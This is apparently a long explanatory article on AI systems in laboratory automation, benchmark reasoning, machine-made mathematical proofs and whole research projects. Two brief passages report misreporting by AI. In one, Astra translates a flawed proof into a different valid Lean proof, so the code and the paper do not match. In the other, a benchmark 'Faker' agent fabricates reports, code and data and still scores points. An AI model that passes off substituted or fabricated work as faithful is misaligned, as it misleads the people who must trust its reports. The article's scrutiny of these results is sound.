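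Most of the gain came from GPT-5's simple suggestion to spin the bacteria to the bottom of the tube, remove half of the liquid and mix the bacteria into the rest before adding the DNA. This step alone improved the result about 36-fold. Biologists usually avoid handling these cells so roughly because they consider them fragile, but the cells survived. Laboratory custom can be overcautious, and a model that doesn't follow it may try something that a trained biologist would not.

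GPT-5's other main idea, which was more original, was to add two proteins, RecA and gp32, that help matching ends of DNA find each other. Together they made the joining step 2.6 times more efficient. OpenAI says that, to its knowledge, nobody had used the two together in this way in a laboratory method. But it doesn't expect the new reaction to replace the standard one for most purposes, because the standard one is simpler and more robust. GPT-5's changes were also compared only with the standard protocol. Biologists who set out to improve that protocol, without having to keep it simple, might have found large gains as well.

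The screening had a statistical weakness. The laboratory measured each of the 44 joining reactions only once, and the best results shaped the next round of proposals. When the scientists retested the top eight, many did less well. Some of this decline is unavoidable when picking winners from single measurements. If all 44 reactions were equally good and each measurement was typically off by 30 per cent, the best-looking one would seem about two thirds better than average through luck alone. Testing the leaders several times before building on them would have cost more, but it would have kept some lucky results out of the next round. The study's designers had set the instructions for each round, so the weakness was not due to GPT-5 alone.

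### Work that still needs experienced hands

The recipe for an experiment leaves out much of what makes it work. In the first round at Ginkgo, GPT-5 noted that supposedly identical mixtures were giving very different results, with a typical spread of more than 40 per cent on some plates. People fixed the problem by diluting some of the chemicals so that the machines could dispense them accurately, and changing others that were forming solid particles. The spread on a typical plate fell to 17 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that laboratory work still involves practical details that need experienced operators.

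The cloning study also tested a robot that could follow instructions in plain English. Its bacteria produced about a tenth as many colonies as those handled by people. But the same modified protocol gave a similar relative improvement for both, 2.1-fold for the robot and 2.4-fold for people. A robot that gets worse results than people can therefore still be useful for comparing two protocols, provided that it lowers the results of both by a similar proportion.

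Models are getting better at the part of this knowledge that is recorded in protocols and results. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* gives results from LabWorkBench, a test in which models link changes in real laboratory protocols to their effects. GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology, scored 63.2 per cent, and the general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 55.8. Without scores for experienced technicians, it's hard to know whether 63.2 is good. On a narrower task, making predictions about RNA sequences, GPT-Rosalind's top ten predictions ranked in the 95th percentile compared with human experts, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. Predicting what a sequence will do is useful when designing an experiment, but the design also requires choosing what to compare the sequence with.

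### Controls and confounders

A control is a comparison that shows what would have happened without the change under test. At Ginkgo, people made sure that every plate had controls. GPT-5 had to submit its designs in a fixed format that set the layout, reference samples, controls and number of repeats. Software rejected designs that broke the rules, and the team asked for twice as many designs as it needed because it expected some to fail. After the robots had run the 480 plates, only two turned out to have basic design flaws. In one, a mistake in GPT-5's unit conversion left every well with only two sugars in it. This record is impressive, but it reflects both GPT-5 and the checking software.

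Confounders, which are factors that vary along with the one under test and could explain the result instead, are harder to catch with software. GPT-5 reported that recipes containing spermidine, a cheap chemical, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre in the last round, compared with 0.131 for those without. It suggested that spermidine helps by stabilising the cell's protein-making machinery. But GPT-5 had chosen which recipes got spermidine. If it mostly added the chemical to recipes that were already promising, they would have done better anyway. A fair test would compare the same recipes with and without spermidine. Smith and colleagues call GPT-5's explanations plausible but say they need further experiments.

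In the cloning study, the scientists did run a test of this kind. They tried the joining reaction with each of the two new proteins alone, and each did worse than the standard protocol, although the two together did better. An optimiser looking only for higher yields would have had no reason to test the proteins separately once the combination had worked.

### The yeast laboratory at Chalmers

A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden chooses its own controls by following a rule that people wrote. It runs on an updated version of King's robot Eve and tests hypotheses instead of optimising a recipe. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) gave it about 60,000 recorded relationships between yeast genes, traits and chemicals. A logic program searched these for patterns, and a statistical model linked the patterns to the levels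 of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in thousands of yeast strains. This produced 1,933 hypotheses.

For example, the program found that yeast strains vulnerable to lithium tended to contain little arginine, an amino acid. The low arginine could cause the vulnerability, or something else about those strains could cause both. Researchers can find out by giving yeast extra arginine and checking whether that protects it from lithium.

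GPT-4o then wrote several plans for testing each chosen hypothesis. A second agent based on the same model picked the best plan, and a third turned it into instructions for the robots. As a control, the system picked an amino acid that the statistical model did not associate with the trait. People prepared stock chemicals, occasionally moved plates between machines, and checked each plan for safety.

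The first tests covered five amino acids. The study reports on nine hypotheses, including one from a follow-up experiment and one that the system checked against data it already had. For three of the nine, the yeast's resistance to a chemical changed in the predicted direction and the control indicated that the effect was specific. Arginine made caffeine more harmful to yeast, and glutamate made spermine more harmful. In the follow-up, aminoadipate partly protected yeast from formic acid. Brunnsåker and colleagues describe all three effects as previously unknown or little studied. However, arginine did not protect yeast from lithium.

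Three correct predictions out of nine is not a bad score, since a wrong prediction can also be informative. For example, lysine was expected to make yeast more vulnerable to very sugary conditions, but it protected the yeast instead, which may be worth following up.

The controls were also useful, because without them a system that records its own findings could have stored false explanations in its database. In one test, glutamine made acetic acid more harmful, but the control, leucine, had an equally strong effect, so the result was not specific to glutamine. In another, the control almost cancelled the harm done by formic acid, while the amino acid under study had a much smaller effect.

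In one of its best decisions, the system checked a hypothesis about proline and formic acid by searching its database, which took almost no resources, instead of running a new experiment. An earlier test with that acid had used proline as a control, and the results contradicted the hypothesis.

The system chooses hypotheses more crudely than Adam did. For each amino acid, it tested the hypothesis with the strongest statistical association, without calculating how much the test would reveal. Such a test may teach very little if everybody already expects the association to hold. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that larger versions will have to choose the hypotheses that yield the most information per run.

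### Deciding what the hypotheses are

All the Chalmers hypotheses had much the same form, in which a change in the amount of one substance inside the cell alters the cell's resistance to another. People chose that form, and it limited what the system could conclude. In the test of glutamate and spermine, the resistance changed as predicted, but the extra glutamate in the food did not clearly raise the amount inside the cells, so the hypothesis may have been wrong about the cause. Brunnsåker and colleagues think that another substance, which the cell makes from glutamate, was probably responsible. The system's measurements revealed the problem, but the form of its hypotheses did not allow for such an explanation.

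With more complicated hypotheses that combined conditions, the language models sometimes confused the expected direction of an effect or misread how the conditions fitted together. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might well do better. But if it were used in the same system, people would still have chosen the form of the hypotheses it received.

In the tests of glutamate with formic acid and glutamine with acetic acid, the amino acid in the food did not reliably build up inside the cells either. A failed prediction in such a case is weak evidence about what would have happened if the amino acid had built up. King says that more autonomous systems will need, among other things, to tell a failed theory from a failed experiment, invent new experimental methods and recognise when an instrument isn't good enough. He says in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological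 discoveries* (Wik, 2026) that human scientists remain essential for setting research priorities and interpreting the broader significance of results.

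## How well AI systems reason from evidence

AI systems have become extremely good at mathematical proof, and in 2026 they helped settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations. It is much less clear how well they reason from messy experimental results. In one large study, agents often ignored the results of their own experiments, but the models tested are now old.

Scientific reasoning means deriving what a hypothesis predicts, weighing the evidence for and against it, and revising it. Suppose fish are dying in a river. A biologist thinks it four times as likely that a factory is poisoning them as that warm water is depriving them of oxygen. She reasons that poison would kill fish mostly downstream of the factory, while warm water would kill them everywhere. Then she finds dead fish upstream. She would have given that finding a 10 per cent chance if poison were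 the cause and an 80 per cent chance if warm water were. The rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the finding if poison ÷ chance of the finding if warm water)

which gives 4 × (0.1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.5. Poison is now half as likely as warm water, so its probability has fallen from 80 per cent to 33.

A student who had read a report on the river could name the cause without doing any of this, and a program could predict the deaths without it. If the factory runs only in summer, when the water is warm, a program that has learned that fish die in July will be right every year, but it can't determine whether closing the factory would save the fish.

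### Exam questions

Question-and-answer benchmarks mostly test whether a model can derive consequences, but they also test recall. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its creators kept questions on which specialists agreed and which most other educated people got wrong, even with internet access. GPT-4 got fewer than 40 per cent right in 2023. By December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was getting about 92 per cent, compared with roughly 70 per cent for people with doctorates in the relevant field. Such a score shows that a model can combine several facts correctly, for example to predict the product of a series of chemical reactions. But every question supplies the information it needs, and none introduces a surprising result halfway through.

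Humanity's Last Exam is harder and covers more subjects, and leading models had scored above 40 per cent on it by June 2026. But in 2025 FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answer to about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, so a model that reasons well from the literature loses marks on those questions.

OpenAI's FrontierScience, from December 2025, comes closer to research. Its olympiad part has olympiad-style problems with short answers. Its research part has open-ended problems that scientists wrote to resemble pieces of real projects, and an answer needs at least 7 marks out of 10 to pass. GPT-5.2 scored 77 per cent on the olympiad part and 25 per cent on the research part. Newer models have probably improved on both scores, but the gap between one model's results on the two parts is still a reason not to treat exam results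 as a measure of research ability. Even the research problems end with a written answer, so the model never has to deal with an experimental result that contradicts it.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. Epoch later found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set in September 2026. The corrections can explain only a little of the rise, because a perfect solver would have scored 58 per cent on the original set even if 42 per cent of its answers had been wrong.

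The FrontierMath problems already had known answers. Epoch also has a set of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI solved two of them within the fixed budget. An open problem may need a method that nobody has invented, or far more work than the budget allows, so an AI system could score nearly perfectly on FrontierMath and still solve few of the Erdős problems.

In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced progress on ten open problems. OpenAI said there had been no progress on the main result for any of them in at least a decade. Specialists who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Combining other people's ideas is a normal part of mathematics and takes reasoning to do successfully, but it means an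 outsider can't tell from a solved problem how much of the thinking was new.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for determining whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, claims that it can. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the proof concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. A vortex spirals inward, and its core shrinks and spins faster until the equations stop giving a finite answer. The Clay Institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI claims to have proved the two in which smooth flows can break down.

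The company had assigned an unreleased model all six open Millennium problems, and one of its researchers said nobody expected it to solve any. The effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 and produced the proof after 88 hours. That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate that the output would have cost a customer about $22 million.

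People contributed too. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had also been working on closely related problems for nearly a year, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see this work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If so, their ideas may have helped the model somewhat, though they would not have given it a finished proof.

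### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

OpenAI released its proof as a 166-page paper and as code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a small program can check every step. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company as saying GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the code.

If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem stated in the code follows from the axioms. People still have to check that this theorem is the one they care about. They also have to check whether the code contains the same argument as the paper, because the code can be correct even when the paper's argument is faulty.

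Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how this happens with a school-level example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a "proof" that wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the original expression is 1 but the factorised one is −1. They asked Astra to translate the argument into Lean, and it returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, although the original argument was wrong.

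Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes release. The paper claims that information about four extra derivatives, or rates of change, is enough to bound a quantity, but the closest result in the code needs five. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different argument. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and make no claim about whether the paper is right. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

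### What outsiders had verified by the end of November 2026

The best-verified result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, after working on it with Anthropic's Claude. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts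 Institute of Technology, also found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reported a few days later that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the code states the real problem. The Lean communities' account is the better source because it describes that check. The Clay Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, but this is little evidence about the proof, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

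Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps that he is not yet expert in.

On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted another Navier–Stokes paper, claiming that solutions to the equations can break down with no outside force acting on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside the team had checked the paper and that the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

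OpenAI had also announced in October that a model had proved part of another Millennium problem. The problem asks for proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists, on a committee that OpenAI convened, said on 10 November that they were satisfied the model had proved the first part. They checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem. OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof, which the committee members said they did not claim to understand fully.

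The largest release has been checked the least thoroughly. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more. A company representative said that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

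OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each of the 372 groups of results answered a different problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9 per cent of them. This figure isn't a success rate, because OpenAI chose which results to publish, some are only partial solutions, and nobody outside the company has checked most of them.

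| Claim | What outsiders have checked | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | The statement and the whole Lean proof | A readable explanation, journal publication |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | The Lean code is public, and the mathematicians who examined it accept the theorem | The written proof, which differs from the code |
| Navier–Stokes with no outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | Nothing reported | The proof and its numerical certificate |
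| Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound (OpenAI) | Five physicists matched the Lean code to the problem | The unreleased written proof |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | Varies, with Lean proofs for many | About half appeared without full verification |

The first two rows of the table are enough to show that AI can carry out, or at least complete, some of the hardest deductive reasoning people have attempted.

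### Changing one's mind

Experimental science depends on the ability to give up a favourite idea, which people are not naturally good at. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told volunteers that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sets of three. Many suspected that the numbers had to go up by two, so they tried sets like 8, 10, 12, which fitted. They would have learned more by trying 1, 2, 3, which breaks their rule but fits the real one, any three numbers in increasing order.

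Scientists learn to ask what they would expect to see if they were wrong. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI agents do not reliably do this. It relies for evidence on *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. In one simulated laboratory, an agent has to identify the ions dissolved in a sample by running chemical tests before the sample runs out. In others, the agent only has to carry out a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation.

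The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label each step of an agent's written record as, for example, forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence or updating a belief, and to mark which steps drew on which. In 68 per cent of the records, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 71 per cent, it never updated a belief. In only 26 per cent, it revised a belief because evidence had refuted it, and in 7 per cent it used several independent tests to assess one hypothesis.

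Some of these figures look worse than they are. Agents ignored evidence most often, at 82 per cent, on tasks with known procedures, where an agent that follows the procedure correctly may never get a result that should change its conclusion. The rate was still high, at 60 per cent, on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, though it would help to know how often human scientists ignore evidence on the same tasks. An agent's written record may also leave out some of what influenced its decisions. Sonnet 4.5, which labelled the records, was one of the three models tested.

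The agents also did badly in a part of the study that did not depend on the labels. The researchers gave them the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps could be enough to improve the results on tasks with known procedures, but on the chemical identification tasks the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Their success was also unreliable, and on the hardest tasks the chance of succeeding in every one of four to six attempts fell below 5 per cent. For comparison, an agent with a 55 per cent chance on each attempt would succeed five times in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

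Ríos-García and colleagues attribute most of this to the underlying model, because the choice of scaffold (or harness) made very little difference. They conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix the problem. But they compared only two scaffolds, both general-purpose and neither built to keep track of beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that planning their work did not by itself lead agents to revise beliefs explicitly, and suggests prompting them to do so. The agent in *EvoSCM* (2026) keeps an explicit model of what causes what and revises it when new evidence contradicts a prediction. This agent explained and predicted results better than ordinary agents in all three domains tested. A scaffold designed for revising beliefs may therefore help a good deal.

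A bigger limitation is that the study's models date from 2024 and 2025. The newest models could hardly have done so well on TasteVal and ARC-AGI-3 while ignoring most of their results, so they must use feedback much better than the study's models did, at least when it arrives quickly and is easy to read. Those tests are less informative about whether a model would abandon a plausible theory because of one awkward result that might be a mistake.

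### Prediction without understanding

Some critics doubt that better scores would show that AI systems reason well from evidence, because a model can predict results correctly without understanding what produces them. Their best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a model on simulated orbits of planets around stars. The model predicted new orbits very accurately. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and looked for a formula that fitted its answers. The formula was not Newton's law of gravitation, and different sets of solar systems gave different formulas. The model had apparently learned tricks for predicting orbits rather than the single law behind them.

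The argument from this result to a conclusion about science goes roughly as follows.

1. The model predicts orbits accurately.
2. It has not learned the law that produces them.
3. Someone who has not learned the law does not understand the orbits.
4. Reasoning scientifically about something requires understanding it.
5. So the model does not reason scientifically about orbits, and other AI systems that predict well may not reason scientifically either.

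Nobody disputes the first premise. The second is well supported, but only indirectly, because a model might represent a law in a form that this test doesn't detect. The changing formulas make that less likely.

The third premise is too strict. Johannes Kepler knew that planets move in ellipses and how their periods depend on their distances from the sun, but he did not know Newton's law of gravity. It would be odd to say that he understood nothing about orbits. Newton could calculate gravity's effects but could not say what caused it. Understanding comes in degrees, so a person can understand part of a subject without finding its deepest law.

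Defenders of AI mainly dispute the fourth premise. They argue that if a system gives the right answers in new cases, its users have no reason to care whether it understands anything. In Scientific American, Ross King said of language models, "It doesn't even know what it's doing is science". That may be true without making the results any worse.

How good this reply is depends on what counts as a new case. Next July is a new case in a weak sense, and the program that predicts dead fish every July will be right then too, but it may be badly wrong if the factory closes. Vafa and other colleagues had earlier trained a model on taxi routes in New York. It gave nearly perfect directions, although the street map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist. This lack of understanding made no difference on ordinary routes, but when the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets and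 the model had to find detours, its accuracy fell to 67 per cent.

So the critics and the defenders can largely agree on a test that uses cases where a shortcut and the real explanation give different answers, such as a closed street or a closed factory. A system that kept passing such tests would have everything that makes understanding useful in research, however it worked internally. Experiments often create these cases because they deliberately change something that had stayed the same in the earlier data.

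The argument is weakest where it generalizes from the orbit model to all AI systems. That model had seen only orbits, while any current language model can state Newton's law. But language models may still fail to apply it. When Vafa and colleagues gave several 2025 language models, including OpenAI's o3, orbit data with some of the forces filled in, the forces they predicted for the rest did not follow Newton's law either. Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, said in 2025 that AI scientists will need to evaluate and adjust their own reasoning to revise theories when new findings come in. Later mathematical results address only part of her concern, because a proof requires discarding failed arguments but not revising a theory about the world.

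People also struggle to understand the new proofs. Hardly anyone had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians wanted a proof that would explain why it is true. Alpöge says that his code "is full of garbage" and that he doesn't yet fully understand it. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct. He told NPR, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the earlier Navier–Stokes proof. AI has already done some of the work of establishing what is true better than people, but these proofs don't yet provide explanations that other researchers can use.

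### From proofs to laboratories

Optimists expect much of this ability to carry over. Working out what a hypothesis implies takes much the same skill whether one starts from axioms or a model of a cell. A system that can keep a thousand-page argument consistent should also be good at detecting when two experimental results can't both be right, or when a theory makes an untested prediction. Theoretical physics and statistics should benefit almost directly because they contain so much mathematics.

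Weighing evidence is different from proving a theorem. In 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian published a computer check of trillions of the points that the Riemann hypothesis describes, and all of them fit the hypothesis. That many successes without a failure would settle almost any question for a biologist, but mathematicians still considered the hypothesis unproved because the next point might have been an exception. Laboratory scientists never get a proof, so they have to judge how much a limited number of imperfect observations should change their minds.

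Experimental sciences have nothing like Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to reject wrong answers. If an AI system generates 10,000 candidate proofs and one is right, Lean rejects the other 9,999. Now suppose the system generates 10,000 hypotheses about a disease, one of them right, and tests each with an experiment that wrongly confirms a false hypothesis 5 per cent of the time. About 500 false hypotheses will pass along with the true one. Repeating the test on those that passed leaves about 25 false ones, and a third round leaves one or two. This works only if the errors are independent. If a contaminated chemical caused them, the same false hypotheses will pass every time unless someone thinks to check the chemical.

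Training has the same difficulty. A developer can reward a model millions of times for proofs that Lean accepts, but in biomedicine, as Zitnik points out, the feedback agents learn from is sparse, delayed and noisy. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, less time than Adam needed to grow a single batch of yeast. Faster robots will help, but they can't make yeast grow much faster. Success in mathematics is therefore most likely to carry over first to fields where a trustworthy simulation can replace most experiments, and much later to fields where researchers have to wait for results from cells, mice or patients.

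## Whole research projects carried out by AI systems

AI systems can now take some research projects from a question to a finished report with little or no help. They do best when people have decided in advance how to score the result. On two open-ended questions in 2026, agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had set the questions rejected the agents' papers.

### From steps to projects

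An agent that is good at each step of a project can still fail at most projects. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute's study of 57 agents, found that the best agents completed up to about 70 per cent of the steps in a project, but no agent completed more than 5 per cent of whole projects. These figures differ slightly from Scientific American's. If an agent has an independent 70 per cent chance of completing each of ten steps, it finishes about 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰) of its projects.

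Steps are rarely independent, though. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the benchmark's harder projects, extracting details of patients' medication from clinical notes. The agent has to try a new kind of prompt, compare it with older kinds, and use two named language models. If it can't load one of those models, it also can't measure that model's accuracy or compare the two.

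The number of projects an agent completes depends on how its failures are spread across projects, as well as on how many steps it fails. Suppose an agent attempts ten projects of ten steps each and fails at 30 of the 100 steps. If all 30 failures fall in three projects, the agent completes the other seven, but if every project has three failures, it completes none.

Li and colleagues ran their own agent, Qiushi Engine, on 40 of the harder projects, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each project has a checklist of what a valid study would need, such as a particular comparison or statistical test. Qiushi Engine met 416 of the 507 required items, or 82 per cent, and completed four projects in full, or 10 per cent. The projects averaged 12.7 items each, so if failures on different items were independent, it would have completed about 8 per cent, or three projects. The best of the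 Allen Institute's agents had completed about 3 per cent of projects in full.

The same formula suggests that success on whole projects will come late and then rise quickly. An agent that met 95 per cent of the items would finish about half of the projects, and one that met 99 per cent would finish almost nine in ten. A low completion rate today is therefore weak evidence that reliable completion is far away.

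Agents can also improve their chances by noticing failures and trying again. An agent with a 70 per cent chance at each of thirteen steps would go from finishing 1 per cent of projects to finishing 29 per cent if it noticed every failure and retried each failed step once. With two retries it would finish about 70 per cent. If it noticed only half of its failures and retried those once, it would finish just 6 per cent. Qiushi Engine's records list 184 rounds of repair over the 40 projects, so it clearly noticed many of its failures. A crash is much easier to notice than badly chosen data, because a crash produces an error message, while a program may analyse badly chosen data without any error.

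The checklists are an imperfect test of research. Bragg and colleagues included an agent called Faker, which made up its reports, code and data without doing any of the work, and it still scored 25 per cent on the harder projects. The Allen Institute has since adopted a stricter scoring model, according to Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026). A perfect score is also a demanding standard, since plenty of published papers would probably miss an item or two. Without scores from human researchers, it's hard to know how bad 10 per cent is.

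Newer models show the same gap between performance on parts of a project and performance on the whole. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 at understanding the literature, writing code and analysing data, but did worse on end-to-end projects. A Claude model judged the work, so the result may be slightly unfair to GPT-5.5. In more recent tests on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a benchmark for agents with 70 tasks taken from scientists' own work, GPT-6 Astra completed 68.1 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 63.3 per cent. Both can evidently do long pieces of scientific work, although a scientist set a definite goal for each task.

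### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI developed with university researchers, is meant to carry out whole research projects in one field, machine learning. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada and colleagues, 2026) described the system in *Nature* in March 2026. It works in four phases, which its best-known paper illustrates.

People first gave the system a broad topic, taken from a workshop on deep learning ideas that unexpectedly fail. In the first phase, a language model listed possible research directions and searched a database of papers to check whether anyone had already tried them. One idea was to add a penalty during training, meant to make a neural network better at combining familiar parts in new ways. For example, a network that has learned to do short sums should also be able to do longer ones built from the same operations.

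In the second phase, the system wrote and ran the code using a branching search. It ran several versions of an experiment, tried to fix those that crashed, and built new versions from the most promising ones. Once a version worked, it tuned the settings, ran the main experiments, and then removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered.

In the third phase, it drew the figures, used a model that can read images to check them, and wrote the paper. In the fourth, a separate program called the Automated Reviewer scored the paper. The paper reported that the penalty had not helped, a negative result that suited the workshop.

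Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI system to a workshop without editing them. Human reviewers gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average above the workshop's usual threshold for acceptance. The other two fell short. Sakana had agreed in advance to withdraw any paper that passed. Its staff had chosen the three papers from a larger number that the system had written, so the system did not decide by itself which of its results were worth publishing. They also found that the successful paper credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong source.

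The AI Scientist can work alone in large part because it can do everything it needs to do on a computer. UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) says the system can currently do research only in computer science, though its developers expect the same approach to work in other fields.

### Systems that share the work with people

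Google's Co-Scientist, announced in February 2025, produces hypotheses and research plans from a goal that a scientist describes in ordinary language. A group of agents proposes hypotheses, criticises them, and ranks them by comparing them in pairs. The agents then modify and combine the leading ideas and compare the results again. Scientists have tested some of the system's suggestions in the laboratory, including existing drugs that might work against a type of leukaemia, and reported promising effects on cells.

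Google's Empirical Research Assistant writes scientific software using a search much like AlphaEvolve's, in which a language model repeatedly modifies the programs that score best. Eser Aygün and colleagues reported in 2025 that it found 40 methods for combining data from individual cells that beat the best human methods on a public leaderboard. It also wrote 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These are strong results, though both tasks had a clear score.

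FutureHouse's Robin comes closest to a complete cycle of laboratory research. In 2025 people asked it to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping certain cells in the eye clear away waste. It then suggested a laboratory test and a list of drugs. People ran the test, and Robin analysed the results and proposed a second round of drugs. One of these, ripasudil, worked better than the best candidate from the first round. Doctors in Japan already use ripasudil for glaucoma. The evidence came from cells in a dish, so it doesn't show that the drug would help patients.

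| System | What people supplied | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | A broad topic and the choice of papers to submit | Ideas, code, experiments, writing and a first review |
| Co-Scientist | The goal, the choice of hypotheses to test and all laboratory work | Hypotheses, criticism, rankings and research plans |
| Empirical Research Assistant | The problem, the data and the scoring rule | Ideas for methods, and the programs themselves |
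| Robin | The disease and all laboratory work | Hypotheses, choice of tests and drugs, and data analysis |

The yeast laboratory at Chalmers, where robots ran the tests, automates more of the physical work than Robin does but gives the system less choice about what to investigate. No system in the table both chose its own field and ran physical experiments.

### Who made the discovery?

What people had already found can be their most important contribution to a project, but a list of the tasks they did leaves it out. Co-Scientist's most famous result concerns pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside the shells of viruses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same pieces could appear in very different species of bacteria. They had worked on the subject for about a decade and had found, but not published, that the DNA can use tails from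 many different viruses. Co-Scientist ranked the same idea first after two days.

But the researchers had given the system an earlier paper by the same team, which already reported that the DNA uses virus tails to spread. Co-Scientist still had to take the last step and infer that tails from a wider range of viruses would work. This is a real contribution, but much smaller than a decade of research, most of which had gone into finding the facts that the system started with.

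A dispute about Claude raises the same problem. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

How much this reduces Claude's credit depends on what the group shared and whether any of it contributed to the discovery. If the researchers told Claude what the enzymes do, and this fed into the later work, then Claude mostly repeated their discovery. If they shared only measurements, and Claude was the first to work out from them what the enzymes do, the inference was its own. If nothing they shared influenced the result, Claude and the group made the discovery independently, although the group may still have been first. OpenAI's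 Navier–Stokes proof raised a similar question about mathematicians who had used the company's products while working on related problems.

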